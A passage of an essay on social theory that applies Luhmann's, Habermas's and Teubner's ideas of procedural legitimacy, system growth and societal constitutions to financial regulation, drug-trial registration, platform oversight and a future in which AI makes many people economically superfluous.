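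Later the dispute moved to law. Harste (2020), in *Law and Morality*, describes how Habermas, in lectures at Harvard in 1988, took up Luhmann's early idea that procedures make decisions legitimate. For Luhmann, a trial or a hearing absorbs conflict by turning a quarrel with wider significance into one person's claim, so the loser is left alone with a private grievance. Habermas argued that a procedure also obliges people to give reasons, and that moral arguments can enter through those reasons. Luhmann answered that this may happen, but nothing guarantees it.

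Harste's example is the 2003 Iraq War. The German foreign minister, Joschka Fischer, told the American defence secretary that a government in a democracy has to make its case, and added, "excuse me, I am not convinced". Demands for justification kept Sweden and Norway out of the invasion, but did not keep Denmark out or stop the United States. So reasons can make a difference, but how much depends on the institutions that demand them.

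One inference from the two positions is that an automated complaints procedure could isolate people without letting their reasons affect the outcome. Software can answer each objection separately, politely and within seconds, so nobody has to notice that thousands of people are making the same one. Robodebt at first isolated its recipients in much the same way.

### Teubner on growth without greed

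Teubner kept Luhmann's idea of closed systems but shared Habermas's concern that systems invade other areas of life. Habermas limited this concern to money and power, while Teubner argued that every function system tends to expand at the expense of other systems, people and nature.

His main example is the creation of money. When a bank grants a loan, it credits the borrower's account, which adds to the money in circulation. Central banks can influence this process only indirectly, through interest rates. Teubner reports that, at the time of writing, money in accounts exceeded cash in Europe by four to one and made up 92 per cent of all money in Britain. Banks create money to finance speculation as well as production. Suppose an investor borrows 10 million euros at 5 per cent to buy flats whose prices are rising by 8 per cent a year. She gains 300,000 euros a year without spending her own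 money, and her purchases help to push prices up, which makes the next loan look safe. If price growth slows to 3 per cent, she loses 200,000 euros a year and sells. If many investors sell, prices fall and the banks are in trouble.

This doesn't require anyone to be unusually greedy, because a cautious bank that refuses such loans during the boom loses customers to its competitors. Teubner adds that this kind of business attracts greedy people, so personal and social compulsions strengthen each other.

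He suspects the same dynamic in other systems. A new statute raises questions of interpretation, which lead to disputes and then to further rules. Research that answers one question raises new uncertainties, which lead to more research. Some growth is necessary, because an economy that runs on credit has to grow. Teubner compares the destructive excess to an addiction, in which an activity continues despite lasting harm. The comparison explains why good intentions are not enough, but it gives no rule for telling necessary growth from excess before the harm appears.

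Teubner doubts that ordinary regulation can cure such an addiction, because companies find a loophole as soon as a law is passed. He looks instead for changes in a system's inner rules. For the economy he favours "plain money", a reform that would take the power to create money from commercial banks and reserve it for central banks. He expects such changes only when a system hits bottom, like an addict who is ready to stop. In his 2011 chapter, this constitutional moment comes when a catastrophe begins and social forces mobilise for change. In an earlier version, Teubner (2010), either a catastrophe occurs or such forces mobilise.

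The years after 2008 count against his expectation. The financial system had nearly hit bottom, and governments required banks to hold more capital. But no large economy introduced plain money, so who creates money did not change. When Swiss voters decided on a version of plain money in 2018, about three in four rejected it.

### Constitutions outside the state

In *Constitutional Fragments* (2012), Teubner generalised the idea of an inner constitution. A state's constitution both creates and limits political power, and he argued that other systems can develop constitutions that do the same for their own media. *Societal Constitutionalism* (Teubner, 2016) traces this development in two directions beyond the nation state, into international politics and into the "private" sectors of world society.

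Golia and Teubner set demanding conditions for a constitution, so a company's code of conduct does not become one just because the company calls it that. The rules must limit a system's growth as well as help it run. People beyond those who make the decisions must be able to object to them. The system must also apply its own medium to itself, as when a central bank uses payments to control the flow of payments, and law must stabilise this arrangement. Golia and Teubner recommend using lawsuits, protest and state law to press systems from outside until they limit themselves. Some critics find it inconsistent to say that systems are closed and yet need outside pressure. Golia and Teubner answer that the pressure is necessary but takes effect only when the system translates it into rules of its own.

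The registration of drug trials, one of their examples, fits this description. Pharmaceutical companies had often published trials with good results and left the others unpublished. In 2004 the attorney general of New York sued the manufacturer of an antidepressant for concealing unfavourable results in children. Later that year the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in a public database from the outset. The lawsuit came from outside science, but the editors used a sanction that belonged to science, refusing to publish researchers who broke the rule. Some trials still go unreported, so the limit works imperfectly.

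The Oversight Board, which Facebook set up to rule on disputed removals of posts, is a weaker example. Golia and Teubner stress that the board gave weight to human rights law in its first decisions, although the company's own rules said little about it. But the company pays for the board, helped choose its first members, and must follow its rulings on single posts but not its advice on general policy. This lends support to Priban's objection, in *Constitutional Imaginaries and Legitimation*, that constitutions of this kind can enhance power and operate independently of public reasoning.

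OpenAI's pauses in 2026 met one of the conditions for a constitution, since the company slowed its own work after serious incidents. They were not yet a constitution, because the company could end them when it chose and no rule gave outsiders a say.

Markou uses the theory to criticise the plan for a computerised legal order, which he describes as an attempt by "computational logic" to colonise law. Writing and printing changed how lawyers worked without replacing legal argument, but he fears that prediction and optimisation would replace it. The comparison is a useful warning, but Teubner's remedy does not transfer easily. A constitution has to bind something that can limit itself, such as a profession or a market with its central bank. Computational logic has no equivalent of editors who can refuse to publish, so any limits would have to apply to the courts that use the software and the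 companies that supply it.

### Pressure from people whom nobody needs

Golia and Teubner trace the energy that creates constitutions to "flesh-and-blood people", including outsiders affected by a system's operations, even if its decision-makers don't recognise their interest. This account has an advantage if AI makes people superfluous, because the economy can still harm people it no longer needs. Those people would have a good claim to be heard, but that doesn't ensure that anyone would listen.

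Suppose a freight company has replaced its drivers and planners with AI and carries goods only for other automated firms. Its lorries keep a town awake every night. The residents cannot strike, because none of them works there, and they cannot boycott a company that sells them nothing. A newspaper report does little harm unless officials or investors read it, because the company's customers are purchasing programs. The residents can still sue or elect a council that bans lorries at night. The company may then buy quieter vehicles and, after enough complaints from other towns, adopt limits of its own.

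The pressure succeeds because the residents still count in politics and law. They would be much weaker if the council depended on the company's taxes and the court used software to dismiss most noise complaints before a judge saw them. Golia and Teubner concede that constitutions outside the state need political power. Their proposal therefore works for people whom one system no longer needs, as long as another still depends on them or at least has to hear them.

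Pensioners are an encouraging example. Employers do not need them, but governments protect their pensions because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. Those who cannot vote or sue sometimes gain protection too. The European Union has banned barren cages for laying hens since 2012, after campaigns by people whose votes and purchases mattered. Such help depends on people whose objections count, and few of them would be left if AI made nearly everyone superfluous within the same few decades.

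In the early version of Teubner's constitutional moment, mobilisation alone is enough, while the later version also requires a catastrophe. The early version gives more hope here. His addict stops because the addiction is ruining him, and the economy had to respond when the banks were undermined by their own lending. But if people lost their influence, the systems would not necessarily be harmed. Payments could continue and courts could go on issuing judgments while the people outside became poorer and less able to object. On the later version, such a slow decline might never produce a constitutional moment.

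People would then have to set limits while the systems still depend on people. They could, for example, write into law that anyone may demand that a person hear their case, or that a public body may not buy software whose decisions it cannot reverse. Some limits can work even when nobody is watching, as the five-second trading pause did in the flash crash.

A rule of that kind deals only with dangers foreseen by the people who wrote it. The pauses for individual shares came only after investors had lost money and regulators had to answer for it. Golia and Teubner likewise think that a constitution stays alive only if people go on contesting it. Rules that people adopted while they had influence could protect them for some time after they lost it, but those people could no longer get the rules changed when a new danger appeared.
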